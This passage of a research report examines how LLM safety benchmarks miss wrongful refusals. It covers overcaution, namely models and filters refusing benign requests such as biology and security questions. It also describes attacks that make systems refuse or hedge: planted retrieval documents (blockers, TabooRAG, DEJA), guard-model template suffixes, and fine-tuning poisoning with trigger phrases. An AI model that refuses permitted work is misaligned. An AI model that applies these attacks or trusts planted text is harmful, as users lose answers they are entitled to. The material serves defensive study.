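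The same cause can also have different effects. A planted document might make a system refuse, state something false or reveal private information, so a tester who knows that an attacker planted a document still doesn't know which service, if any, the user lost.

The formula assumes that the prompts are safe. That was reasonable for Zhang, Xiong and Mao, who used general questions, programming tasks, mathematics problems and reading exercises that few policies would exclude. With more contentious requests, a tester would have to apply the second condition before using the formula. Like the scoring in the blocker trials, the formula leaves out any prompt that the system refused before the attack.

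### What NIST and OWASP include

The NIST taxonomy treats availability as more than a matter of exhausted computers. In discussing instructions that an outsider plants in material a model will read, Vassilev and colleagues say that an attacker can make a model unusable, and give "failure to generate helpful outputs" as an example. An attacker can also block particular capabilities. They describe several ways to do these things:

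- The planted text can tell the model to carry out a slow task before it answers.
- It can tell the model that it isn't permitted to use a tool, such as a search engine.
- It can make the model format its output in a disruptive way, for example by replacing letters with look-alikes that break a later step, or by ending the reply before it has begun.

Only the slow task works by using up time or computing power. The false ban on a tool comes closest to an induced refusal, because the attacker supplies a rule that the operator never made and the model follows it. Vassilev and colleagues don't list attacks that make a system refuse a harmless request on safety grounds. Their definition of availability includes such attacks, but a tester who worked only from their examples could easily overlook them.

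OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, has concentrated much more on resources. Its 2023 list of the ten most critical security risks for applications built on language models had an entry called "Model Denial of Service". The 2025 list replaced it with a broader entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which describes what can happen when an application lets people run excessive and uncontrolled queries. None of the entry's seven examples involves a refusal. Four concern overloading the system or running up the owner's bill, and three concern copying the model or stealing its internal details.

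The recommended defences, which include limits on input size, user quotas and timeouts for computationally heavy requests, would do little against an induced refusal. A refusal is usually shorter than an answer, so a system under this attack may use less computing power than normal, and an operator watching for a surge in consumption wouldn't see one.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026, in which Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. The security company Invicti (2026) reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the entry's emphasis moved from denial of service to "cost asymmetry", in which an attacker spends almost nothing to make the operator spend a great deal. Respan (2026), another software company, summarises the entry's scope as denial of service, unsustainable cost, degraded service and theft of the model. By both accounts, the entry is still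 mainly about excessive use. Yuanhe Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, which concerns attacks that make models generate far too much.

For the new edition, OWASP also checked its community's votes against 6,639 incidents, largely from public vulnerability databases, but the votes still counted for three-quarters of the ranking. People are unlikely to report a refused question to a vulnerability database, so the ranking is poor evidence of how often users lose answers to refusals.

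OWASP's list classifies induced refusals mostly by their cause. Planted instructions would come under Prompt Injection, which Respan describes as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. Tampering with training data would come under Data and Model Poisoning. A soft failure might also count as Misinformation, which includes incomplete output if it is credible enough to influence a decision. The list has no entry for unanswered questions, so a company could work through all ten risks and discover that planted text changes its assistant's replies without counting how many legitimate questions the assistant had stopped answering.

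## What LLM safety scores count and what they leave out

The claim that a safety score for a large language model (LLM) can conceal lost service has five steps:

1. The testers calculate the score from harmful requests only.
2. They count a refusal of a harmful request as a safe response.
3. A system that refuses every request therefore gets the best possible score.
4. A system that refuses only the harmful requests gets the same score, so the score alone can't separate good judgement from blanket refusal.
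5. The score can therefore conceal lost service.

Steps 1 and 2 are facts about particular benchmarks, true of some and false of others. The rest is logic. Let H be the set of harmful requests in the test, and let s(h) be 1 if the testers judge the reply to request h safe and 0 if they don't. The safety score is

S = (sum of s(h) over every h in H) / (number of requests in H)

If a refusal always earns a 1, a system that refuses everything scores S = 1. The formula doesn't include legitimate requests, so a system with any value of S could wrongly refuse any share of them. The same problem arises in computer science, where a program that does nothing satisfies nearly every safety property.

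Step 5 is only the claim that a score *can* conceal lost service. Showing that it does also requires evidence that real systems refuse legitimate requests and that readers of the score have no other figure to consult. The realistic concern is a model that handles arithmetic and recipes normally but refuses too much on medicine, drugs or computer security. No company would sell a model that refused everything, because its developers would notice.

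### Where the factual premises hold

OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is the refusal rate, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The increase is good evidence that Astra resists these jailbreaks better, but the tests don't measure how either model responds to a network administrator's ordinary question.

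HarmBench also fits both premises in its original 2024 form. All its prompts request harmful content, and a trained classifier labels each reply by whether it complies, so a refusal counts as a failed attack. The first full release of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works similarly. It grades a system by the share of its replies to hazardous prompts that break content rules, and a flat refusal usually breaks none.

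HELM Safety, a test suite from Stanford University, doesn't fit the first premise. Its first version combined five tests, including XSTest, which contains many safe requests that sound dangerous. Maintainers can change what a suite's score counts from one release to the next, so anyone making the five-step argument has to check it against a particular version.

Dual-use requests make the second premise more troublesome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a trial by the security company Gray Swan. An automated attacker tried to extract information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and failed on the other 198 queries.

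That result is close to perfect as a measure of resistance to attack, but it also means that 98 dual-use queries got no useful answer despite a persistent attacker's attempts. Many of those refusals may have been correct, since Anthropic deliberately blocks some dual-use work for general users, but we can't tell how many from a count of the attacker's failures.

Graders can also apply a stricter standard than the one in the second premise. In its main test of harmful requests, Anthropic counts a reply as harmless if it doesn't facilitate the requested harm, whether the model declines or redirects the conversation safely. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Graders flagged such replies for their procedural detail, although many of the replies discouraged drug use. Anthropic calls the grading deliberately conservative.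 Fable 5.1 scored lower than an earlier model, Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the difference to requests about illegal substances.

A bare refusal would have passed, so a developer could raise this score by training the model to leave out advice on reducing harm, which some users may badly need. The score would rise whether or not this counted as a loss of availability, which depends on the service's policy on such advice.

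### Counting refusals by their wording

The easiest way to score a large number of replies is to search them for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used this method to test defences against jailbreaks on three small open models, with two collections of harmful requests and seven jailbreak methods. Their keyword attack success rate is the share of replies that contain no phrase from a list of refusals. Because they knew this rule could misjudge replies, they also had GPT-4o rate each reply for harm from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Their results show how far the two methods can differ.

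| Test | Keyword attack success rate | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B with no defence, against a jailbreak method called GPTFuzzer | 52% | 4.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a defence that analyses the user's intention, on plain harmful requests | 12% | 1 |

In the first test, the keyword rule classed 48 percent of the replies as refusals, but GPT-4o can have rated at most 6 percent of all the replies harmless. If a share p of the replies had a rating of 1 and all the others had the maximum of 5, the average would be 5 − 4p, and the actual average of 4.76 is possible only if p is at most 0.06. At least 42 percent of the replies must therefore have contained a refusal phrase even though GPT-4o rated them harmful to some degree, which can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

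In the second test, the keyword count errs in the opposite direction. An average of 1 means that GPT-4o rated every reply completely harmless, but 12 percent were counted as successful attacks because they contained none of the listed phrases. A reply that changes the subject or explains the law would be counted this way. GPT-4o can misjudge replies too, but it would have to be wrong about more than two-fifths of those in the first test for the keyword count there to be correct.

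A keyword rule makes the second premise true by definition, since it counts only refusals as safe. It would also be unreliable for measuring wrongful refusals, because it would count a helpful reply to a medical question that began "I cannot diagnose this, but" as a refusal, and a soft failure that contained no listed phrase as an answer.

Ding and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness. One defence, Goal Prioritization, instructs a model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the average keyword attack success rate across the seven jailbreak methods from 67 to 5 percent, but it also cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 72 to 61 percent. SAGE, Ding and colleagues' own defence, has the model check a request for harm before replying. It cut the attack success rate to 1 percent and lowered the MMLU score only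 to 71 percent.

Results like these partly answer the five-step argument, because developers rarely look at a safety score alone, and an ordinary exam would expose a model that refused everything. But a refusal and a wrong answer get the same exam mark, and most exam questions have little to do with the sensitive subjects on which a cautious model is likely to refuse too much.

### Benchmarks built to catch wrongful refusals

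Many testers send legitimate requests on sensitive subjects for this reason. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) tried to fix an earlier test of theirs, which had fitted the five-step argument. The first version, released in December 2023, asked models to help with cyberattacks and had a second model judge whether they complied. The researchers then observed that training a model to reject unsafe prompts could make it reject benign ones too. Many of their test prompts were also ambiguous. Someone who asks for help scanning a network for open connections may be planning a break-in or checking their own office's network.

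Their remedy was the False Refusal Rate, the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for a particular kind of unsafe prompt. Each rate covers one risk, so a tester calculates one rate for cyberattacks and could calculate another for medical advice. To measure the rate for cyberattacks, the researchers wrote "borderline" prompts on subjects such as cyberdefence, which might look malicious to a model but show no malicious intent.

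Bhatt and colleagues found only a small trade-off in the models of early 2024. Many could help with borderline requests and still reject most requests for help with attacks. The finding showed early on that a model can be safe without refusing everything. Developers have since replaced those models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Another test in the same suite includes an attacker. The tester gives the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, then adds text meant to make it break the rule. A judge checks whether the password appears in the reply. These attacks succeeded between 26 and 41 percent of the time, depending on the model. A model that refused to reply at all would have kept every password secret, so here too a refusal counts as a pass. The suite tests hostile text and legitimate requests separately, but it doesn't test whether putting hostile text around a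 legitimate request would make the model stop answering.

By 2025, testers could assemble a wrongful refusal score from several existing benchmarks. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *AIXAMINE*, describe a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that runs more than 40 tests in eight groups, which it calls services. Over-refusal is one of the eight and draws on four collections:

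| Collection | Prompts | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | 10 |
| WildGuard, innocuous prompts | 971 | 2 |
| XSTest | 450 | 18 |
| OKTest | 350 | Not divided |

These collections focus on safe prompts that a model might take for unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. XSTest has 250 such prompts, along with 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. If a tester scored all 450 by whether the model responded appropriately, a model that refused everything would score 44 percent and one that answered everything would score 56 percent, so a model would have to tell the prompts apart to do well.

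The platform gives each service its own average. A model that refused everything would do very well on the six tests under "safety alignment" and very badly under "over-refusal", and the full report would show both scores. Deniz and colleagues also count a reply of "I don't know" as a pass on the tests for invented facts and a failure on the tests for over-refusal. That is reasonable, because admitting ignorance is better than making up a date but doesn't help someone who asked a simple, harmless question. A refusal can therefore raise some safety scores and lower others, and an average over all eight services would partly cancel out these effects.

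### Refusal figures in system cards

The largest developers now publish both kinds of error for many of their models. For its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic tested the model on clearly harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and on benign requests, sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, from the same areas and in the same languages. It ran both sets twice, once through its programming interface (API) with no standing instructions and once with the instructions it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai.

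| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | Harmless replies to harmful requests, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the consumer site's instructions raised both the rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and the rate of refusals to benign ones. With Fable 5.1, harmful replies fell from about 53 to 5 per thousand harmful requests, while wrongful refusals rose from none to about 3 per thousand benign requests. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff, but a reader who saw only the results for harmful requests wouldn't know that refusals of benign ones had increased.

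The table also contains a small, real example of step 4. On claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have almost identical safety scores, 99.54 and 99.53 percent, but Fable 5 refused 0.59 percent of the benign requests and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent. Few users would notice this quarter-point difference in refusals. Both models are far from blanket refusal, at least on this test.

How well a model refuses malicious requests and how well it helps with legitimate ones can differ more when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, among the models Anthropic tested as agents, Opus 5.5 helped with dual-use and benign security tasks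 at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. A ranking based on malicious requests alone would put Sonnet 5 ahead of its predecessor and Opus 5.5 last, without showing how each model handled legitimate requests.

OpenAI divides its results in much the same way. Its evaluations hub lists two main metrics for disallowed content, which an automatic grader applies to both a standard set and a harder "challenge" set. The first, "not_unsafe", checks that the model produced no output that breaks OpenAI's policy. The second, "not_overrefuse", checks that the model complied with a benign request. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that on these tests the newer model handled unsafe requests better and also refused fewer harmless ones. That comparison doesn't establish how often Astra still refuses harmless requests.

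### Testing the model without its filters

Anthropic ran the tests in the table above without the safeguards it adds when people use the models. This matters because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's filters block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them for the vetted organisations that use Mythos. The card's figure of 0 percent on the API covers both products, though they differ in how much they block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the successors to both products.

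The earlier Fable 5 shows how much the filters can add to refusals. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested the finished product. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the product switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, on roughly 8 percent of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

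These findings don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because Vals AI measured something different, the model and its filters together on the two subjects that the filters cover. Not all of those blocks were mistakes, either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology even after it cut the biology blocks in August. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95 percent of sessions, across all kinds of use, involved no switch. A biologist's experience of the product could still be completely different from a novelist's.

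The outside testers also had to decide how to score tasks on which the product switched to an older model. Artificial Analysis gave credit for the older model's answers. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Suppose that a product switches on 8 of 100 tasks, the older model solves 5 of those, and the main model solves 80 of the other 92. Including the older model's answers gives a score of 85 percent, and counting refusals as failures gives 80 percent. The 85 percent score is closer to what the user receives, while the 80 percent score is closer to showing what the user loses by not getting the model they chose.

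Anthropic does test its filters for wrongful blocking in another part of the same card. It reports that Fable 5.1's filters flagged every harmful example in one cybersecurity evaluation. That measure, called recall, has the same weakness as the refusal rate, since a filter that blocked everything would also have perfect recall. Anthropic therefore sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them the filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. For someone who defends networks, this test is a better guide than the 0 percent figure because it includes the filters and uses real requests.

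### What the published figures still omit

The charge that safety scores conceal wrongful refusals is too broad. It holds for some figures, and others are designed to prevent it.

| Evaluation | What it measures about wrongful refusals | Attacker trying to cause them? | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, original version | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak refusal rate | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
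| CyberSecEval 2 | Refusals of borderline security prompts | None described | Apart from the attack results |
| aiXamine | Refusals of safe prompts from four collections | None described | In its own score, apart from safety alignment |
| OpenAI's evaluations hub | Refusals of benign requests | None described | In its own metric |
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 | Refusals of sensitive benign requests without filters, and blocks on defensive coding with them | None described | In two chapters, apart from the harmless reply rate |

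If an evaluation measures wrongful refusals, only the way people use the results can hide them. A company choosing a model might sort a list by safety alignment and ignore the over-refusal column. A news story might quote only the share of jailbreaks the model refused. Reporting the two rates separately is still better than averaging them, because an average could give the same score to a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little.

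None of the columns measures refusals that an attacker causes. Anthropic's tests do include adversaries, such as simulated users who try to lead the model towards harm over a long conversation, but these adversaries try to elicit harmful answers, not refusals. The 0.34 percent figure comes from benign requests sent as single messages without interference. It therefore doesn't show how many of the same requests the system would refuse if an outsider planted text among its documents.

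## Experiments in which an attacker makes a model refuse

Security researchers have begun to measure the attacker-induced refusals that published evaluations leave out. Their experiments, all done in laboratories, cover question-answering systems, guard models and simulated robots.

### One planted document

In the blocker trials, Shafran and colleagues let the attacker add one document to the collection and keep editing it, but not change or delete anyone else's. The attacker could question the system as often as they liked, but didn't know which language model it used or how many documents it fetched. An employee who wants to hide complaints in a company's customer feedback might be in this position. The attacker also had to know the exact wording of the target question, which is realistic when staff fill in a standard questionnaire, but less so when people ask in their own words.

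A blocker begins with a copy of the question, so that the system will fetch it, and continues with text that stops the system from answering. In the test, the system fetched the blocker for the question asked more than 97 percent of the time and never fetched one written for a different question.

The researchers tried three ways of producing text that stops the system from answering. A direct instruction to refuse stopped from under 10 percent to 90 percent of answers, depending on the model and the kind of refusal. Text written by another language model usually did worse. Their main method was an automated search that repeatedly changed a string of words and kept the changes that brought the system's reply closer to a chosen refusal. The resulting text was mostly gibberish and contained no instruction.

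A question counted as blocked if the system answered it before the blocker was added but not afterward. Wrong answers still counted as answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies and agreed with a human on more than 90 percent of the roughly 100 replies the researchers checked.

The researchers excluded between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions because the system didn't answer them even without a blocker. The success rates therefore cover only the remaining questions. In one setting, Llama-3.1-8B left 51 of 100 questions unanswered without an attack. Blockers stopped it from answering 73 percent of the other 49, so users lost about 36 answers per 100 questions.

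The search-based attack targeted each model in 12 settings, one for each combination of two document collections, two embedding models and three kinds of refusal. The averages below give every setting equal weight.

| Model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 72% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 73% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51% | 60% | 55% |
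| Vicuna-7B | 41% | 54% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 45% | 36% |

A blocker also pushes out one of the five useful documents that the system would otherwise fetch, and that alone might cause some answers to disappear. In a control test, the system fetched four documents and no blocker. Llama-2-7B lost 10 percent of its answers, Mistral-7B lost 5 percent and Vicuna-7B lost none, so the blocker's text caused most of the lost answers in the attack.

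Blockers rarely worked on a model other than the one the attacker had used to develop them. Transferred blockers stopped 0 to 19 percent of answers among the six small models, and 0 to 13 percent on eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The blocker's text may not have caused all of these losses. Blockers developed on the other five small models stopped about 8 percent of Llama-2-7B's answers on average, no more than it lost when it had one document fewer.

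The researchers also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions each. It blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack can therefore work on larger models, but ten questions per model are too few to estimate how often it does.

These blockers were easy to detect because their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rephrasing the user's question cut the attack's success rate to between 2 and 16 percent. But it also changed which questions were answered when there was no attack. Depending on the model, 5 to 14 percent of questions were answered only in their original wording, and 6 to 10 percent only when rephrased.

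### Whether safer models are easier to block

Shafran and colleagues then asked whether a model's safety score predicts its resistance to blocking. They compared their results with DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores toxicity, privacy, robustness to small changes in wording and several other qualities. Llama-2-7B, the model they had blocked most easily, had the best scores overall and for avoiding toxic output among the models they could compare on the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2024.

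The robustness scores didn't match the models' resistance to blockers either. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B scored well above Mistral-7B for robustness on DecodingTrust, but Mistral resisted blockers at least as well as Vicuna and much better than Llama. The researchers concluded that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to blockers. They suggested that a model trained to avoid toxic answers will refuse more readily when there is a hint that an answer might be toxic.

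This comparison covers only three models, because the leaderboard used compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter ones. For Mistral, the leaderboard scored a variant called OpenOrca, not the version the researchers attacked. Even if trustworthiness and vulnerability were unrelated, the most trusted of three models would have a one-in-three chance of being the easiest to block.

The researchers looked at three more benchmarks and described their safety rankings as uncorrelated with resistance to blocking. The rankings they list suggest something more interesting:

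| Ranking | Order of models |
|---|---|
| Most easily blocked first | Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B |
| SALAD-Bench, safest first | Both Llama-2 models, Llama-3, Mistral-7B, both Vicuna models |
| ALERT, safest first | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B |
| SafetyBench | Llama-2-7B below Llama-2-13B and both Vicuna models in some tests, and level with Vicuna-7B in others |

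The models that SALAD-Bench ranks as safer tend to be easier for an attacker to block. The rank correlation is about 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Among the three models ranked by ALERT, the safer ones are also easier to block. Only SafetyBench shows the opposite pattern, and it consists of multiple-choice questions, which a model can't pass by refusing.

The researchers' conclusion therefore has more support than they claimed, but the support is still weak. The three most easily blocked models all came from Meta, and something else about Meta's training could explain both their safety scores and how easily they were blocked. The researchers' ranking is also unstable. By the averages in the earlier table, Llama-3.1-8B was easier to block than Llama-2-13B, and Vicuna-13B was easier to block than Mistral-7B, which reverses the researchers' order for both pairs.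 With those changes, the correlation with SALAD-Bench falls to about 0.71.

The proposed cause is more doubtful than the correlation. If caution about harm were responsible, blockers aimed at a safety refusal should have worked much better than blockers aimed at a reply of "not enough information". On Llama-2-7B they did only slightly better, averaging 67 percent against 61, and on Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B they did slightly worse. The search also stopped as soon as "I don't know" appeared in a reply, whichever refusal was the target, so many of the blocked questions may have ended in the "I don't know" that the system's own instructions called for. Whatever the cause, a buyer could not have learned from Llama-2-7B's DecodingTrust score that one planted document per question could stop about two-thirds of its answers.

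### A planted reason to refuse

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabooRAG, an attack based on the idea that an attacker can use a model's own safety training to make it refuse. The attacker plants a document that presents the subject of a harmless question as risky to discuss. The document contains no gibberish and no instructions. For a question about who someone is, it might describe an invented court order that protects the person's identity.

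The attacker in this study never queries the target system and doesn't know which models it uses. They practise on their own stand-in system, where one language model drafts a document, another tries to answer the question with that document among its sources, and a third judges whether the reply is a refusal. Once a draft causes a refusal, the attacker plants it in the target's collection. Li and colleagues expected such documents to work on the target too because developers train their models to be careful about similar subjects, such as physical harm, social bias and legal compliance. Li and colleagues call this overlap "alignment homogeneity".

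They tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three datasets. Natural Questions and MS MARCO were also used in the blocker trials, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one article. Like Shafran and colleagues, they counted only questions that a model answered without the attack. They then repeated the test with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screened each new document for signs of an attack before it entered the collection. The table gives the share of answers that TabooRAG turned into refusals, without and with this filtering.

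| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% → 60.5% | 53.0% → 52.9% | 61.3% → 60.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6% → 66.1% | 50.3% → 49.7% | 62.4% → 50.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8% → 62.0% | 53.3% → 52.6% | 68.3% → 63.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% → 62.3% | 46.0% → 45.2% | 64.5% → 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% → 62.8% | 56.4% → 55.7% | 80.0% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% → 67.0% | 65.5% → 64.1% | 77.6% → 69.2% |
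| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% → 80.7% | 65.0% → 63.8% | 86.3% → 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% → 60.0% | 59.6% → 58.9% | 61.1% → 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% → 73.1% | 68.5% → 67.8% | 94.5% → 76.0% |

Filtering lowered TabooRAG's average success rate from 66 to 62 percent. It weakened earlier attacks far more when Li and colleagues ran them on the same models. The best earlier attack in each of the 27 combinations of model and dataset averaged 37 percent after filtering. One earlier attack, WDoS, which wraps an instruction to refuse in a safety warning, blocked between 82 and 99 percent of HotpotQA answers without the filter and at most 7 percent with it. Before filtering, TabooRAG was the strongest attack in only 17 of the 27 combinations, so its clearest advantage is that it avoids a filter designed to catch a different kind of attack.

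The search-based blockers were much less effective on newer models, even without a filter. On Natural Questions, they stopped 64 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers but only 22 percent of GPT-5.2's. They also needed about 3,900 calls to a language model for each document, compared with nine for TabooRAG.

TabooRAG documents transferred much better than blockers did. Documents that the attacker had tested only on Llama-3-8B stopped 83 percent of GPT-5.2's answers to Natural Questions. Across all pairings of a practice model with a target, the lowest rate was 42 percent. The main obstacle was getting the system to fetch the document. With GPT-5.2, the system fetched it for 82 percent of Natural Questions and refused 76 percent, and for MS MARCO it fetched the document for 71 percent of questions and refused 69 percent.

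Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that shared safety training explains this. First, the nine models tended to fail on the same questions. Results from other developers' models predicted whether a given model would refuse, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Second, they examined the internal activity of five open models. TabooRAG documents consistently pushed this activity towards the pattern that harmful requests produce, while the earlier attacks did so less on more capable models.

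A simpler possible explanation for the overlap between models is that some planted documents are more convincing than others, and any model that believes one has a reason not to answer. The researchers showed that the vocabulary of the questions and documents couldn't account for the overlap, but vocabulary is a poor measure of how convincing a text is. The evidence from internal activity supports their view better, since it connects the refusals to how the models handle harmful requests. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, judged the replies and was also one of the targets, although the researchers had people check its judgements.

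A refusal might be the right response if the invented court order were real. The system's error comes earlier, when it trusts a document that a stranger supplied. A second check on each refusal lowered the rate on Natural Questions only from 76.3 to 75.9 percent, perhaps because the planted document gives the checker the same plausible reason to refuse. A fake-news detector lowered the Natural Questions rate to 54 percent but made almost no difference on MS MARCO. Rephrasing the question cut the rate on MS MARCO from 69 to 44 percent but did little elsewhere.

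### Fluent replies that leave out the answer

An attacker who wants to avoid attention may prefer a soft failure to a refusal, because a refusal shows the user that something is missing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes DEJA, an attack designed to cause soft failures. The attacker plants one document per question and refines it using the system's replies. The document makes the matter look disputed or uncertain, so the model hedges. A user who asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California" might get a well-written paragraph that discusses the song and mentions conflicting accounts but never answers the question.

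A soft failure contains no refusal to count, so the researchers created an Answer Utility Score. A language model rates each reply from 1 to 5 based on whether it resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information rather than padding.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.9 | Hard failure: the reply refuses or reports too little information |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: the reply is fluent and relevant but avoids the key facts |
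| 3.6–3.9 | The reply gives useful background but lacks details needed to settle the question |
| 4.0–5.0 | The reply answers the question |

They began with 100 questions from each of three datasets and kept those that scored at least 4.0 without an attack, which excluded between 5 and 33 questions per test. During the attack they had the system fetch six documents instead of five, so the planted document did not displace a useful one. Shafran and colleagues had to check for such displacement separately.

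DEJA caused soft failures on 80 to 98 percent of questions when tested on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B with one of the two embedding models. The highest rates were on questions about personal finance, where there were no hard failures. On HotpotQA, 4 to 14 percent of replies were hard failures.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues applied JailbreakBench's automatic classifiers to the replies and found jailbreak and refusal rates of practically zero. A tester using those classifiers would have concluded that the system neither caused harm nor refused anyone, although it had stopped answering at least four-fifths of the questions. The refusal classifier seems to have missed some obvious failures too, since up to 14 percent of the HotpotQA replies scored in the lowest band for utility.

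The high success rates call for some caution because the attack chose its documents using the Answer Utility Score, which the researchers also used to measure success. A document could score well partly by exploiting the rater's quirks. As a check, the researchers had four graduate students and other language models rate replies, and they report that both supported the automatic scores. The main targets were small models from 2023, and the researchers did only limited tests of whether the documents also work on commercial models.

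The vague replies in this experiment count as lost service because the system had answered the same questions before the attacker invented the dispute. Hedging is the right response when reliable sources disagree about a song's origin, and a good answer then describes the disagreement.

### Guard models that block harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao attacked safeguards through the prompt template that a user's software adds to every request. They searched for a short addition to the template that would make a safeguard block any harmless request. They started with harmful text and altered and shortened it until it looked meaningless but still triggered the safeguard.

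How well the attack worked depended heavily on the attacker's access. The table shows the share of harmless requests blocked when the addition came at the end.

| Attacker's access | Target | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the target's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Queries to the target only | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Queries to the target only | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| Queries to the target only | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
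| Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

With full access, an attacker could block more than 97 percent of requests on Llama Guard 3 by adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words. The added text began as something harmful and could still contain fragments of it, so the guard model might have been right to react. The researchers therefore banned a list of toxic words from the additions. The attack then needed about 49 characters, but it still blocked 97.6 percent of requests.

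Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable to this attack. When the addition appeared at a random place in the request, the original version blocked 54 percent of requests, the second 80 percent and the third 84 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that developers have paid too little attention to false positives.

GPT-4o did much better, and Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that step-by-step reasoning protected it from meaningless text. They didn't test that explanation, and GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. It also differs from Llama Guard in size and is a general assistant rather than a guard model.

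An attacker who can tamper with training data can make a model refuse harmless requests without having to find any special text. Researchers fine-tuned commercial models on examples in which an assistant refuses such requests. Ten examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57 percent of harmless requests, but GPT-4o only 2 percent. When they instead used 20 examples to train the models to refuse requests containing an innocent-looking phrase, GPT-3.5 refused 78 percent of requests with that phrase and GPT-4o refused 13 percent.

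Two existing defences against jailbreaks reduced the success of the template attack. One overwrites random stretches of the incoming text, and the other adds text designed to counteract an attacker's. But with either defence in place, the guard models caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of harmless ones when nobody was attacking. An operator who adopted either defence to restore service would lose most of the guard model's protection.

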